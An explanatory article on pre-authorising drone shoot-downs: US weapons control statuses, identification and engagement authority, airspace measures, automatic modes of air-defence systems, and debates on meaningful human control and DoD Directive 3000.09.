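# Advance permission to shoot down drones: weapons-free zones, weapons control statuses and human control

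## What authorising drone shoot-downs in advance means

Advance permission to shoot down drones is authority to fire that a commander gives before any particular drone has appeared. The commander sets conditions, and air defenders may fire on whatever meets them. Military writers also call this pre-authorisation or pre-delegation. The idea is older than drones, since a missile or a fast aircraft can arrive before a headquarters has answered the radio. Drones have made it more urgent because small ones are hard to spot and an attacker can send many at once. Shahed-136 attack drones made up 66% of Iran's counterattack operations between 28 February and 9 March 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems*, an account of a handbook by the Pentagon task force that coordinates American drone defence.

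The standard terms for these permissions are easiest to take from American military doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should fight, because the United States publishes a lot of it.

### One drone, step by step

Suppose a small quadcopter is flying towards an ammunition depot guarded by a U.S. Army brigade. The Pentagon task force puts the speed of such drones at 20 to 45 miles an hour, so the quadcopter could cover a mile in as little as 80 seconds. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), ATP 3-01.81, the manual for brigades and smaller units, sets out the sequence the defenders follow in that time.

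First, a radar, camera, microphone or soldier with binoculars detects an object. The Army advises units to use several types of sensor because no single type works every time. The defenders then track the object, following it long enough to know its position and course. The object, now called a track, may turn out to be an enemy drone, a friendly one, a police helicopter or a flock of birds. Meanwhile, a warning travels by radio from platoon to company to battalion to brigade, or in the opposite direction if the brigade's own radar found the drone, and each relay uses up some of the 80 seconds.

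Next, someone identifies the track. Positive identification relies on evidence about the object itself: its shape, its radio emissions and its reply to an electronic "identification friend or foe" challenge. Procedural identification relies on whether the object is flying where, when and how the airspace plan allows. The Army prefers positive identification and expects units to combine the two. Neither is easy for the quadcopter, because many friendly drones carry no friend-or-foe equipment and both sides may fly the same model.

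The Army then makes two decisions, whether to attack the drone and by what means. Nonphysical methods, such as radio jamming and false satellite-navigation signals, disrupt the drone's links or take them over. Physical methods damage or destroy the aircraft, and the Army lists small arms, explosive munitions, lasers, microwaves, nets and spray foam among them. Kinetic fire is a narrower category, meaning guns, missiles or interceptor drones that destroy a drone by impact or blast. Bullets that miss fall to the ground, as does the wreckage of any drone that is hit. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the task force treats kinetic methods, in which it includes nets, as the most dangerous to people and property nearby and as a last resort.

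After the shot, the crew assesses the result. The Army keeps other weapons tracking the same drone so that they can fire in turn if the first one misses.

Publications divide the sequence differently. A quick reference guide that the same task force issued in 2026 has four steps, as Task & Purpose's *Military publishes handbook* reported: detect, track and identify, defeat, and report. However the steps are divided, people normally make two judgements, declaring what the track is and ordering or permitting fire on it.

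### Who may identify and who may fire

American doctrine treats these judgements as separate powers. Identification authority is the power to declare a track friendly or hostile, and engagement authority is the power to order or permit fire on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the U.S. armed forces' common manual on air and missile threats, set out both in an edition replaced in April 2023.

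Identifying a track and permitting fire can be assigned to different people because the tasks require different knowledge and carry different risks. Whoever identifies a track needs a live sensor picture and a list of friendly flights, so the Joint Chiefs expect commanders to delegate that work to the tactical level, while making sure the officer there can do it in real time. Whoever permits fire accepts the consequences, which may include a lost friendly aircraft or an incident that widens the war. The Joint Chiefs therefore describe a commander who lets junior headquarters prepare an engagement, for instance by ordering a missile unit to track and target an aircraft, but keeps the permission to fire at a higher level "to prevent inadvertent escalation". How high depends partly on how well the force can tell friend from foe. Where the means of identification are poor, a regional radar and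 control centre may be the lowest tactical level with engagement authority, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*.

Under the Army's scheme, the brigade determines who holds identification authority, while the division above it delegates engagement authority. A lieutenant beside the radar at the depot might therefore be allowed to declare the quadcopter hostile but still need permission before anyone shoots. The Army lets units delegate engagement authority further down, and acknowledges that this speeds up the response but makes destroying a friendly drone more likely. Advance permission is the fullest form of this delegation, because the gun crew already holds engagement authority and can fire without asking, within the stated conditions.

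### The three weapons control statuses

The basic way to authorise drone shoot-downs in advance is to set a weapons control status, an order stating when air defence weapons may fire. The U.S. Army also applies it to rifles and machine guns. A status can cover particular weapons, types of aircraft or volumes of airspace, so a brigade may set one status for drones and another for helicopters at the same time. A weapons-free zone is a bounded volume of airspace in which the least restrictive status applies.

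In the Army's wording, "UAS" means unmanned aircraft system and "ROE" means rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons.

| Status | The U.S. Army's wording for drones (August 2023) | What it means for the unidentified quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | "Engage any UAS" unless it is "positively identified in accordance with ROE as friendly." | The crew may fire. |
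| Weapons tight | "Engage only UASs identified as hostile in accordance with ROE." | The crew waits until someone with identification authority declares it hostile. |
| Weapons hold | Fire is allowed "only in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority." | The crew does not fire, even after a hostile identification, unless it must defend itself or receives an order. |

The difference between weapons free and weapons tight is that a weapons-free crew may shoot when nobody can tell whose quadcopter it is, and a weapons-tight crew may not. The Army introduces the statuses as conditions under which weapons "are permitted" to fire, so "engage" is not an order, and a weapons-free crew can still hold back, for example because there is a village behind the drone.

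Weapons tight can also permit more than its name suggests, depending on what counts as identifying something as hostile. Under the procedural method in joint doctrine, defenders may assume that an aircraft is hostile if it breaks the airspace rules and nobody has positively identified it as something else. If the commander has closed the airspace over the depot, the quadcopter's presence there might be enough for the crew to fire under weapons tight, even if nobody knew anything about the drone except its position.

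A May 2025 edition with the same number has replaced the August 2023 edition, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*. The Army has since begun revising the manual again, as it reported in *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026).

### Self-defence and warning conditions

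Units under weapons hold may still fire in self-defence because that right does not come from the weapons control status, which regulates a unit's part in the wider air defence. According to U.S. Air Force counterair doctrine, the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, and it covers the threat of attack as well as an attack in progress.

The limits of self-defence are less clear. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the force of doctrine, adds that self-defence may or may not extend to the defence of others, which commanders normally settle in special instructions. If the quadcopter passes over the gun crew and heads for a neighbouring unit's fuel trucks, a crew under weapons hold might have to ask permission to stop it. It can also be unclear whether a drone threatens an attack. A drone that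 hovers at a distance with a camera is not attacking anyone, yet the Army tells every unit in such a drone's path to assume that the enemy has observed it and to prepare for artillery or mortar fire. Someone on the spot has to judge whether the drone is enough of a threat to justify shooting it down in self-defence.

An air defence warning condition states how likely an attack by hostile aircraft or missiles is, but does not authorise anyone to fire. People easily confuse it with a weapons control status because both are short code words sent over the same radio nets. Red means that an attack is imminent or in progress, yellow means that one is probable, and white means that one is improbable. Subordinate commanders may raise the condition for their own area but may not lower it. A brigade can be at red and weapons hold at the same time, for example while its own aircraft are returning through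 the airspace from which it expects the attack. The Air Force lists warning conditions and weapons control statuses as separate tools of air defence, alongside fire control orders, which start or stop particular engagements.

### What the person does when the weapon fires

A weapons control status does not specify whether a human or a machine picks the target. Under weapons free, a soldier with a machine gun needs no superior's approval to shoot, but still looks at the drone and what is behind it before choosing to fire. An automatic gun with the same permission may fire without anyone making that check. The arguments over advance permission are mostly about automatic guns, so the degree of human involvement needs separate terms.

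Under per-target approval, a person authorises fire on each drone separately. This may be the gunner or an officer at a screen some miles away. Under supervised automatic fire, the system selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the supervisor does nothing, the system keeps firing. Under unsupervised fire, the system selects and engages targets with nobody in a position to intervene. Per-target approval can work with or without advance permission, but both automatic forms need it because no one authorises the individual shots.

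A weapon does not always fit one description, because some steps can be automated and others not. The Patriot missile system and the U.S. Navy's Aegis ships can identify tracks automatically, with "no man in the loop", as the Joint Chiefs put it. An officer can therefore approve every shot while relying on labels that no person has checked. The Joint Chiefs consider automatic identification useful when the sky is too crowded for operators to keep up, but warn that it can lead to fire on friendly aircraft or civilians, or shield an enemy aircraft that the system has mislabelled. The Air Force calls for "great caution" with autonomous identification.

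Under the Pentagon task force's 2026 handbook, as summarised by Inside Unmanned Systems, artificial intelligence sorts sensor data and flags anomalies but does not decide what to engage. The task force still expects to allow more autonomy in contested combat than in homeland defence.

Meaningful human control is a disputed standard from the international debate over autonomous weapons. It requires people to keep enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene in the use of force. When a person approves each target, the standard can be applied to the moment of approval, by asking what that person knew and whether he or she could have refused. Now suppose that an officer at the depot puts a set of automatic guns under weapons free at noon, and the guns destroy a quadcopter at dusk. The officer also made a decision, perhaps a more careful one, with maps and flight plans to hand and no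 time pressure. But the quadcopter had not taken off at noon, and the officer knew nothing about it. Do people still control the shots if they decide before the targets exist?

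## How a standing permission to fire is written and enforced

How much the officer at the depot decided at noon depends on what the order contained. An order that only set the guns to weapons free would let them fire at nearly everything within reach until someone changed the status. A usable permission has five limits: the weapons control status, the volume of airspace where it applies, the class of target, how long it lasts, and who may change it.

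A brigade may not put all five in one place. The U.S. Army directs a battalion to take the weapons control status from one annex of the brigade's order and the airspace plan, which shows friendly flights, from another. The battalion then adds its own criteria for engaging drones, and companies rehearse them. A gun crew's permission depends on all these documents, so the crew can be wrong about it if one is missing or out of date.

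### Status and class of target

The brigade's air and missile defence cell can set separate statuses for aeroplanes, helicopters and drones, so the same machine-gun crew can be weapons free for small drones and weapons hold for helicopters. If an unknown helicopter and an unknown quadcopter appear together, the crew may shoot at the quadcopter but not the helicopter, unless the helicopter attacks or a higher authority orders fire. The split makes sense near the depot because mistakenly shooting down a helicopter kills its crew, while the same mistake with a quadcopter destroys only a machine. A commander can also set different statuses for different weapons, for example by making interceptor drones weapons free and keeping machine guns weapons tight because their bullets travel so far.

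"Drones" is a broad class, which American forces sort into five groups by weight, speed and usual altitude. Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 pounds and normally fly below 1,200 feet, while Group 3 drones weigh between 56 and 1,320 pounds and fly as high as about 18,000 feet. The U.S. Army warns that the lines between groups are not rigid. A group can also include aircraft from both sides. The Army gives the Shahed as an example of a hostile Group 3 drone and the RQ-7B Shadow as an example of a friendly one, so "weapons free for Group 3" would cover both.

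The crew also cannot weigh a drone in flight, so it has to work out the group from a radar echo or a shape in a camera. An order is easier to apply if it describes the target by things that sensors can measure. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, a manual for units that are not air defence specialists, calls such rules hostile criteria. They can combine speed, altitude and heading within a given volume of airspace, and can include known features of enemy aircraft or a hostile act. The joint force commander issues them, or the area air defence commander if authorised. Under weapons tight, the criteria determine what the crew may treat as hostile. Under weapons free, they can keep the permission from covering every unknown object in the sky.

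### The volume of airspace

The successor to the May 2010 edition of *JP 3-52*, the U.S. armed forces' common manual on airspace control, defines a weapons-free zone as a way to protect key assets or facilities other than air bases. Commanders normally use one around something of high value, or where command and control is limited. Setting one up takes two authorities. The area air defence commander declares weapons free, which gives gunners permission to fire. The airspace control authority, who runs the system that keeps aircraft apart, establishes the zone so that pilots know where not to fly.

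Air bases have a base defence zone instead. Friendly aircraft have to use the runway, so the zone has set procedures for entry, exit and electronic identification. It extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach. In a hypothetical example from the U.S. Air Force, the base commander receives authority through the airspace control order to use the base's own air defences inside the zone. The zone does not set a weapons control status, so a base can have a defence zone and still be at weapons tight all year.

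In some zones, missile crews have less freedom to fire. In a fighter engagement zone, fighters are normally responsible for air threats, and surface-to-air missile crews may fire only in self-defence or at targets that have been positively identified as hostile and assigned to them by a higher authority. These limits are stricter than weapons tight, even though nobody has announced a change of status.

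An air corridor is a route reserved for friendly aircraft so that their own side does not fire on them as they cross a defended area. A safe lane is a two-way corridor that joins an air base, landing site or base defence zone to nearby routes. Minimum-risk routes are temporary routes for fast aeroplanes crossing the combat zone at low level, and traverse levels are heights at which aircraft can pass over low-level defences. In *JP 3-52*, the airspace control plan gives the position and size of planned safe lanes, while the airspace control order lists the active ones, so a crew needs the latest order to know whether a lane is open.

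The limits described so far concern where the target is, but a gun can fire at a drone well inside the zone and hit a house outside it. No-fire sectors deal with this problem. They are spans of direction, sometimes with a minimum angle of elevation, in which a weapon must not fire, whatever is flying there. Ships have them to keep guns from hitting the ship's own masts, and a gun on land can have one that covers a village.

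### Identification by procedure

Lanes and zones also help defenders identify aircraft by comparing each track with the airspace plan, a method called procedural identification. Suppose the plan allows friendly drones to return to the depot only along a river, below 300 feet, between 01:00 and 01:10. A track that meets all three conditions counts as friendly. A track that comes over the hill at 02:00 does not, and the rules may let the defenders treat it as hostile.

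This kind of identification needs no equipment on the aircraft, a great advantage for small drones. But it only shows whether an aircraft is keeping to the plan. A friendly drone that the wind has blown off the river fails the check, and an enemy drone that happens to follow the river at five past one passes it.

Positive identification, by sensor or transponder, also has gaps. Visual recognition can identify both friendly and hostile aircraft, if the crew can tell the models apart and the two sides do not fly the same one. A friend-or-foe transponder mostly identifies friends. A valid coded reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little, because the transponder may have failed or the pilot may have switched it off on purpose. *JP 3-52* includes map lines marking where friendly aircraft stop transmitting their identification signal and where they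 start again.

Many small friendly drones carry no transponder. Transponders add weight, cost and battery drain to an aircraft that may weigh only a few pounds, and commercial drones do not come with military ones. Military transponders also use secret codes, which no army wants to lose with every drone that crashes behind enemy lines. The number of drones makes the lack of transponders more serious. Braszko and Marvel (2025), in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control*, the foreword to a U.S. Army handbook, expect each manoeuvre brigade to use hundreds of drones soon.

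As a remedy, the U.S. Army wants airspace plans to include specific measures for controlling friendly drones and keeping them apart from other traffic. These measures help only gun crews that know about them, and the Army acknowledges that units without an air defence and airspace management cell and its computer systems cannot keep track of current friendly flights by themselves. They rely on higher headquarters to send that information.

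Under weapons free, crews may not fire on aircraft they have positively identified as friendly. A drone without a transponder that flies the correct route at the correct time is identified only by procedure, and whether that is enough depends on the rules of engagement. A careful order would settle this by listing the friendly drone routes and telling crews to treat anything on them as friendly.

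### Start, end and lost communications

In joint doctrine, a commander declares a weapons control status for a particular area and time. The simplest time limit is a pair of clock times, but the order can also tie a change of status to an event. American air defence battalions plan such changes before the fighting starts. In one model plan, the batteries with the two forward brigades stay at weapons tight through four decision points, even though the air defence warning goes to red at the third. They become weapons free only at the fifth, when scouts report enemy helicopters and an air assault is imminent.

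Events can also end a permission early. For the depot, sensible triggers would be the launch of friendly helicopters nearby, the loss of the radar picture, or the return of civilians to an area they had left. Someone has to watch for each event and be able to reach the crew.

A unit that loses all contact with higher and neighbouring headquarters becomes autonomous, and its commander takes full responsibility for its weapons. According to the U.S. Army, the rules of engagement in force at that point normally stay in force until contact returns. Changes that headquarters had already scheduled still take effect on time.

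It is safer to put the end time in the original order and make any extension depend on a message. If a permission runs from 22:00 to 04:00 and the crew's radio fails at midnight, the crew remains weapons free, but the permission still ends at 04:00 without a further message. If headquarters had instead granted weapons free "until further notice" and planned to cancel it by radio at 01:00, when friendly drones were due, the cancellation would never arrive and the guns would still be weapons free when the drones returned.

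An enemy who jams the radio can prevent the extension, and the defenders may then lose their permission during an attack. A commander who fears this more than losing friendly drones might set a longer period at the start or write a second period into the order.

### Who may change the order

According to the U.S. Air Force, the area air defence commander can delegate the power to set warning conditions, weapons control statuses and fire control orders down to the tactical level, and specifies the conditions under which others may use it. Different types of aircraft can have different levels of control, so a battery might manage engagements of drones while a much higher headquarters manages those of aeroplanes. A commander could sensibly let the people on the spot narrow or suspend a standing permission to fire at any time, but let only the headquarters that granted it widen or extend it.

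A headquarters can protect one aircraft without changing the whole permission, because fire control orders govern single engagements whatever status is in force. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop engaging a particular target. Crews must also divert or destroy missiles already in flight if that is technically possible, but bullets cannot be recalled. Under "cease fire", crews stop shooting at an object but keep tracking it, and missiles in flight continue. It is usually used to stop two weapons from attacking the same aircraft. "Stop fire" is for dangerous faults inside the firing unit, and anyone in the unit who notices one may give the order.

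### How machines carry the limits

A gunner can remember the order or look it up, but an automatic weapon needs the same limits entered as settings. The best-known example is the Aegis combat system on U.S. Navy ships. Its operators enter if-then rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. The "if" part can refer to a track's identity, range, altitude, speed or heading, and the "then" part sets what the system does with a matching track. A hypothetical statement might cover any track within 15 miles that is flying low and fast towards the ship and is not labelled friendly.

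The system's mode determines whether a person approves each launch. In semi-automatic operation, the system tracks the target and prepares the engagement, but an operator has to approve the launch. In Auto-Special mode, it launches at tracks that satisfy an active statement without operator approval, although the crew can intervene. The statement sets the zone and the class of target, and the crew may have written it hours or weeks before the missile or drone arrives.

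Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that is the last line of defence on many warships, has cruder limits. In its automatic mode it searches, detects, tracks, fires and assesses the result by itself. Using data from its own radar, it mostly checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that operators can adjust. Phalanx does not check friend-or-foe replies. It identifies targets by how they move, much as procedural identification does, but without the list of friendly flights that a human controller would have. The crew therefore has to decide when to switch the gun to automatic, and take it out of automatic when a friendly aircraft approaches. The U.S. Army uses a land-based version to protect bases.

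Operators of the Patriot missile system set engagement and identification separately. Engagement can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification can be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore identify every track itself and let the system fire automatically, or do the reverse. In automatic mode, an "engage hold" order stops Patriot from engaging one specified target but leaves it free to engage others. The order does not stop missiles already in flight.

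Settings can enforce a limit more consistently than a tired gunner can, but only if the system measures the relevant quantity. Conditions such as "below 1,000 feet" and "approaching" are easy to program. A person has to apply a condition such as "unless the village has been reoccupied", and may also have to enforce the time limit. If the software has no timer, the order can expire at 04:00 while the gun stays in automatic until someone turns it off.

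### One order, four tracks

Suppose the depot has grown into a supply base with a helicopter pad but no runway. The base has automatic guns that a supervisor can stop. Its order for the night, invented for this example, reads as follows.

| Limit | Entry in the order |
|---|---|
| Status | Weapons free for the automatic guns against drones. Weapons hold against helicopters and aeroplanes. Outside the hours or the zone, weapons tight against drones. |
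| Volume | A circle with a radius of one mile around the base, from the ground to 1,000 feet. The guns may not fire into the helicopter lane to the north-east or the sector to the south, where there is a village. |
| Class of target | Drones, meaning tracks with a small radar echo and a speed of 15 to 130 miles an hour. Friendly drones return along the river to the west, below 300 feet, between 01:00 and 01:10. |
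| Time | 22:00 to 04:00. The permission ends early if the base loses its radar picture. |
| Who may change it | The duty officer may narrow or suspend it. Only the division may widen or extend it. Anyone in the gun crew may call a stop. |

At 23:40 an attack drone crosses the edge of the zone from the north-west, at 600 feet and 115 miles an hour. It will reach the centre of the base in about 31 seconds. It has a small echo, its speed is within the range, and no friendly drone is due. The guns may fire, and in automatic mode they do so without further approval. Nobody has established that the drone is hostile, but weapons free does not require that. If the same drone had come over the village, the guns could not have fired while it was in the southern sector, and the base would have had to rely on jamming, shelter or a weapon elsewhere.

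At 01:07 a friendly scout quadcopter with a weak battery is returning at the right time but in the wrong place, because its pilot has sent it straight across the hills instead of along the river. It carries no transponder, and its echo and speed of 30 miles an hour fit the class of target, so the order permits the guns to destroy it. The flight from the edge of the zone to the centre takes two minutes. That may be long enough for the pilot to notice the mistake and call the base, and for the duty officer to mark the track as friendly or order the guns to hold fire. If nobody calls, the crew can shoot down a friendly drone without breaking any rule.

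A medical helicopter arrives at 02:30 to collect a casualty. It slows to land, so its speed falls within the range set for drones. It is still protected because its radar echo is far too large for the permitted class of target, it is in a lane into which the guns may not fire, and its transponder gives a friendly reply. If bad weather pushes it out of the lane, the other two protections remain, but both could fail at once if trees hide most of the helicopter from the radar and the transponder is broken. Only its route protected the scout quadcopter. The weapons hold for helicopters would also shield an enemy helicopter until a higher authority ordered fire or the crew had grounds for self-defence.

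At 04:01 another attack drone crosses the edge of the zone at the same height, speed and bearing as the one at 23:40. The permission has expired and the base is at weapons tight. The crew may still shoot if someone with identification authority declares the drone hostile, or in self-defence, which the U.S. Army extends to other forces in a unit's vicinity. The drone will probably qualify on either ground, but a person now has to make that judgement about this drone in about 31 seconds, or longer if the radar picked it up further out. The guns should no longer be in automatic. If the supervisor forgot to switch them over, they will fire as they did at 23:40, but without authority. If the division had approved two more hours at 03:50 but jamming had cut off the base since 03:30, the crew would not have received the extension, and the permission would still have ended at 04:00. If the division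 had written a second period, from 04:00 to 06:00, into the original order, the guns would be weapons free at 04:01 even without radio contact.

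## The view that commanders keep control by setting the limits

Defenders of advance permission regard the supply base's order for the night as human control exercised a few hours early. Nobody approves the shot at the attack drone at 23:40, but it follows from a decision that a person had much longer than 31 seconds to make.

They first argue that an officer writing the order at noon has time to check maps and flight plans and ask a lawyer, while an operator with half a minute does not. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, observes that training can speed up gut reactions, up to a point, but not reflective reasoning. If a decision to use force needs reflection, someone has to do that thinking before the attack. Devitt opens with a test from Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, under which whoever decides must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information,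 and must answer for the result. The officer has much more time than the operator, but not better information about the drone.

A weapons-free order also binds the crews and guns that carry it out, and someone has to answer for it. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Defenders of advance permission want the officer who signs a weapons-free order to take responsibility in the same way.

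Ramos would object to the comparison, because he opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. The air just above a supply base is much more cluttered, with birds, scout drones and medical helicopters. His experience is also a reason not to rely too much on last-moment approval, since he approved a specific engagement when every source agreed and was still wrong.

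Finally, the intended targets are machines with nobody aboard. The International Committee of the Red Cross, as Devitt reports, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select and attack people, and air defence against drones falls outside that ban. But the Red Cross also asks for effective supervision and timely intervention over autonomous weapons generally, including those aimed at machines. The absence of people aboard also leaves open whether the law counts the order or each shot as the "attack" that someone must judge.

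### Control spread across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that debates about autonomous weapons tend to look only at the last person in the chain, asking what the operator knows and does when the weapon selects and strikes its target. On her account, this focus is why it may seem odd to credit an officer who is asleep at 23:40 with control over a gun. Even with ordinary weapons, the operator is only one part of the process. In NATO's targeting process, a commander sets objectives, analysts find and study possible targets, specialists match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians, the commander decides, and a unit plans and carries out the mission. Others then assess the result.

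A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a building may never see the building and may know little about why it is on the target list. Judged by the moment of release alone, the pilot has rather poor control. Yet the strike as a whole may be closely controlled, because other people studied the target and approved it. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed, and that judging whether it is meaningful requires examining the whole process.

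The work in a weapons-free zone is similarly divided, from the commanders who set it up to the supervisor who watches the guns, and none of them controls everything. If that alone made the zone unacceptable, many ordinary air strikes would be unacceptable too.

The comparison fails in one respect, though. In a planned air strike, somebody in the chain has studied the building that the bomb will hit, but nobody behind the weapons-free zone could have studied the drone that arrives at 23:40 when they wrote the order. The chain has studied only a type of object and an area of airspace. Ekelhof's argument rebuts the demand that the person nearest the weapon must know everything, but it leaves open how much the chain as a whole must know about each target.

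### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They borrowed from work on free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person can control an action without being able to do otherwise at that moment, if the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea into two conditions for machines.

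Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts where it operates. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The usual illustration of tracing is a drunk driver, who may be barely conscious when he hits someone but is responsible because he was sober when he chose to drink and drive.

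Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so a weapons-free zone could meet both, depending on what the order contains.

At the supply base, the people who wrote the order had reasons to destroy attack drones and to spare helicopters, villagers and their own scouts. When the attack drone arrives at 23:40, the guns respond to its size, its speed and a line of fire away from the village, which match those reasons reasonably well. When the friendly scout comes back over the hills at 01:07, the match fails because the guns cannot sense whose drone it is. The base as a whole can still track the reason to spare the scout if the pilot calls and the duty officer acts in time. If nobody calls, tracking fails for that shot. A beacon on the scout that the guns could read would fix most of this problem.

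A defender could reply that the commander accepted the loss of a few scouts after weighing it against the loss of the base, so the guns' fire still reflects the commander's reasons. That reply is fair if the commander did weigh the two. It would be a poor defense if the guns shot down a helicopter, because the commander had already decided that helicopters were not to be shot at.

Every order has a signature, but a signature alone does not meet the tracing condition. Suppose the guns have no timer and are still in automatic at 04:01. If the officer who signed the order knew this and told nobody to switch them over, the failure traces to that officer. If the officer gave a clear instruction and the supervisor forgot it, the failure traces to the supervisor. If the manufacturer had described the guns as stopping by themselves, part of it traces to the designers. The worst case is that each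 of them reasonably believed somebody else had dealt with it.

Per-target approval has to meet the same two conditions. An officer who approves each shot based on a computer's label, without knowing how the computer assigns labels, could fail to meet either one.

### Advance control directives and meaningful human command

Devitt proposes that commanders exercise control beforehand through an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which people record how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would authorise an autonomous system's actions in advance, in an explicit contract that investigators could later compare with what happened.

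Most of the work would come before commanders sign the order. In what Devitt calls advance control planning, decision makers use the system extensively in development, simulation, exercises and trials, until they are confident that it can identify legitimate targets and that people will be held responsible for deploying it. Devitt would slow down simulations of fast systems so that people can work through each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones, such as undersea surveillance vehicles, so that people do not lose interest. The officers at the supply base might replay a raid at a tenth of its real speed, add a scout returning by the wrong route, and see how the guns respond before writing the order.

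This would add something to a weapons control status, which is a short instruction with no evidence that its author understands the weapon. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a method for developing such a contract but leaves others to write the legal instrument, including the requirements, prohibitions and limits that a particular weapon would need. Devitt also treats it as an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

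The medical comparison is also weaker than it first appears. A patient gives instructions about their own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. Doctors turn to the patient's document because the patient can no longer answer, whereas the commander could usually be asked if there were time. The comparison fits best when an attack is too fast to ask anyone.

Devitt suggests understanding meaningful human control through "meaningful human command", meaning command that keeps people responsible and accountable without constant direct control. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose the phrase as a replacement for meaningful human control in military work with robots. They find "control" limiting because they think it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. In the Australian doctrine they use, command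 consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is the narrower task of making sure orders are carried out.

Their model is mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. They trace the practice to the Prussian army. The commander states an intent, sets the acceptable risk, rules and constraints, and monitors progress. A weapons-free order involves much of this. The commander of the supply base wants the base to survive the night, has set the zone and the target class, and has someone watching.

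Mission command also depends on subordinates who understand the commander's intent and use their initiative to serve it. A sergeant who saw a small, damaged drone flying home from the friendly side might well hold fire, even under weapons free, because the sergeant knows what the order is for. An automatic gun only checks whether the track meets the conditions. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, answering "Yes and No" for several of them. The gun lacks the judgement that commanders rely on in a sergeant, even if the relationship is called command, so the limits in the order have to make up for that.

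### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy has something in common with this view. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

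This definition conflicts with the claim that the commander selected the targets by naming their class. A "specific target group" can be one particular flight of enemy aircraft, but the Department of Defense excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of aircraft. An order that lets automatic guns fire on "drones", or even on "Shaheds", therefore selects no targets in the department's sense. The guns select the targets, which makes them autonomous weapons however carefully the officers drew the zone.

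The Pentagon requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. The quoted phrase has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the setting.

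Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Guns that keep firing at 04:01 because nobody has switched them over are hard to reconcile with that rule. Forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. Operators need training, clear information about which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and a clear procedure for switching functions off.

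Autonomous weapons normally also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. Each review requires approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Several uses are exempt, including some that closely resemble the supply base example.

| Hypothetical use | Senior review? |
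|---|---|
| Automatic guns that a supervisor can stop, protecting a staffed base from a mass drone attack | Exempt |
| The same guns on a crewed ship, protecting the ship | Exempt |
| Supervised automatic guns protecting uncrewed vehicles on operations | Exempt |
| Guns that fire only at drones an operator has selected | Exempt, as semi-autonomous |
| An automatic jammer that uses no lethal force, with nobody supervising it | Exempt, if aimed only at equipment |
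| Automatic guns at the base with nobody able to intervene | Required |
| Supervised automatic guns that may also select and fire at the people launching the drones | Required |

For supervised guns at a base or on a crewed ship, the exemption covers local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", when approving each target is hardest. It removes only the senior review. The tests, the legal review and the requirement for human judgement still apply. Commanders must also get senior review before changing how they use the weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption, such as removing the supervisor to save staff.

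The exemption shows that the Pentagon regards supervised defence against saturation attacks as ordinary enough to handle through normal channels. It is weaker evidence that the people involved understand enough, because the directive is mainly meant to manage risk and forbids very little. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

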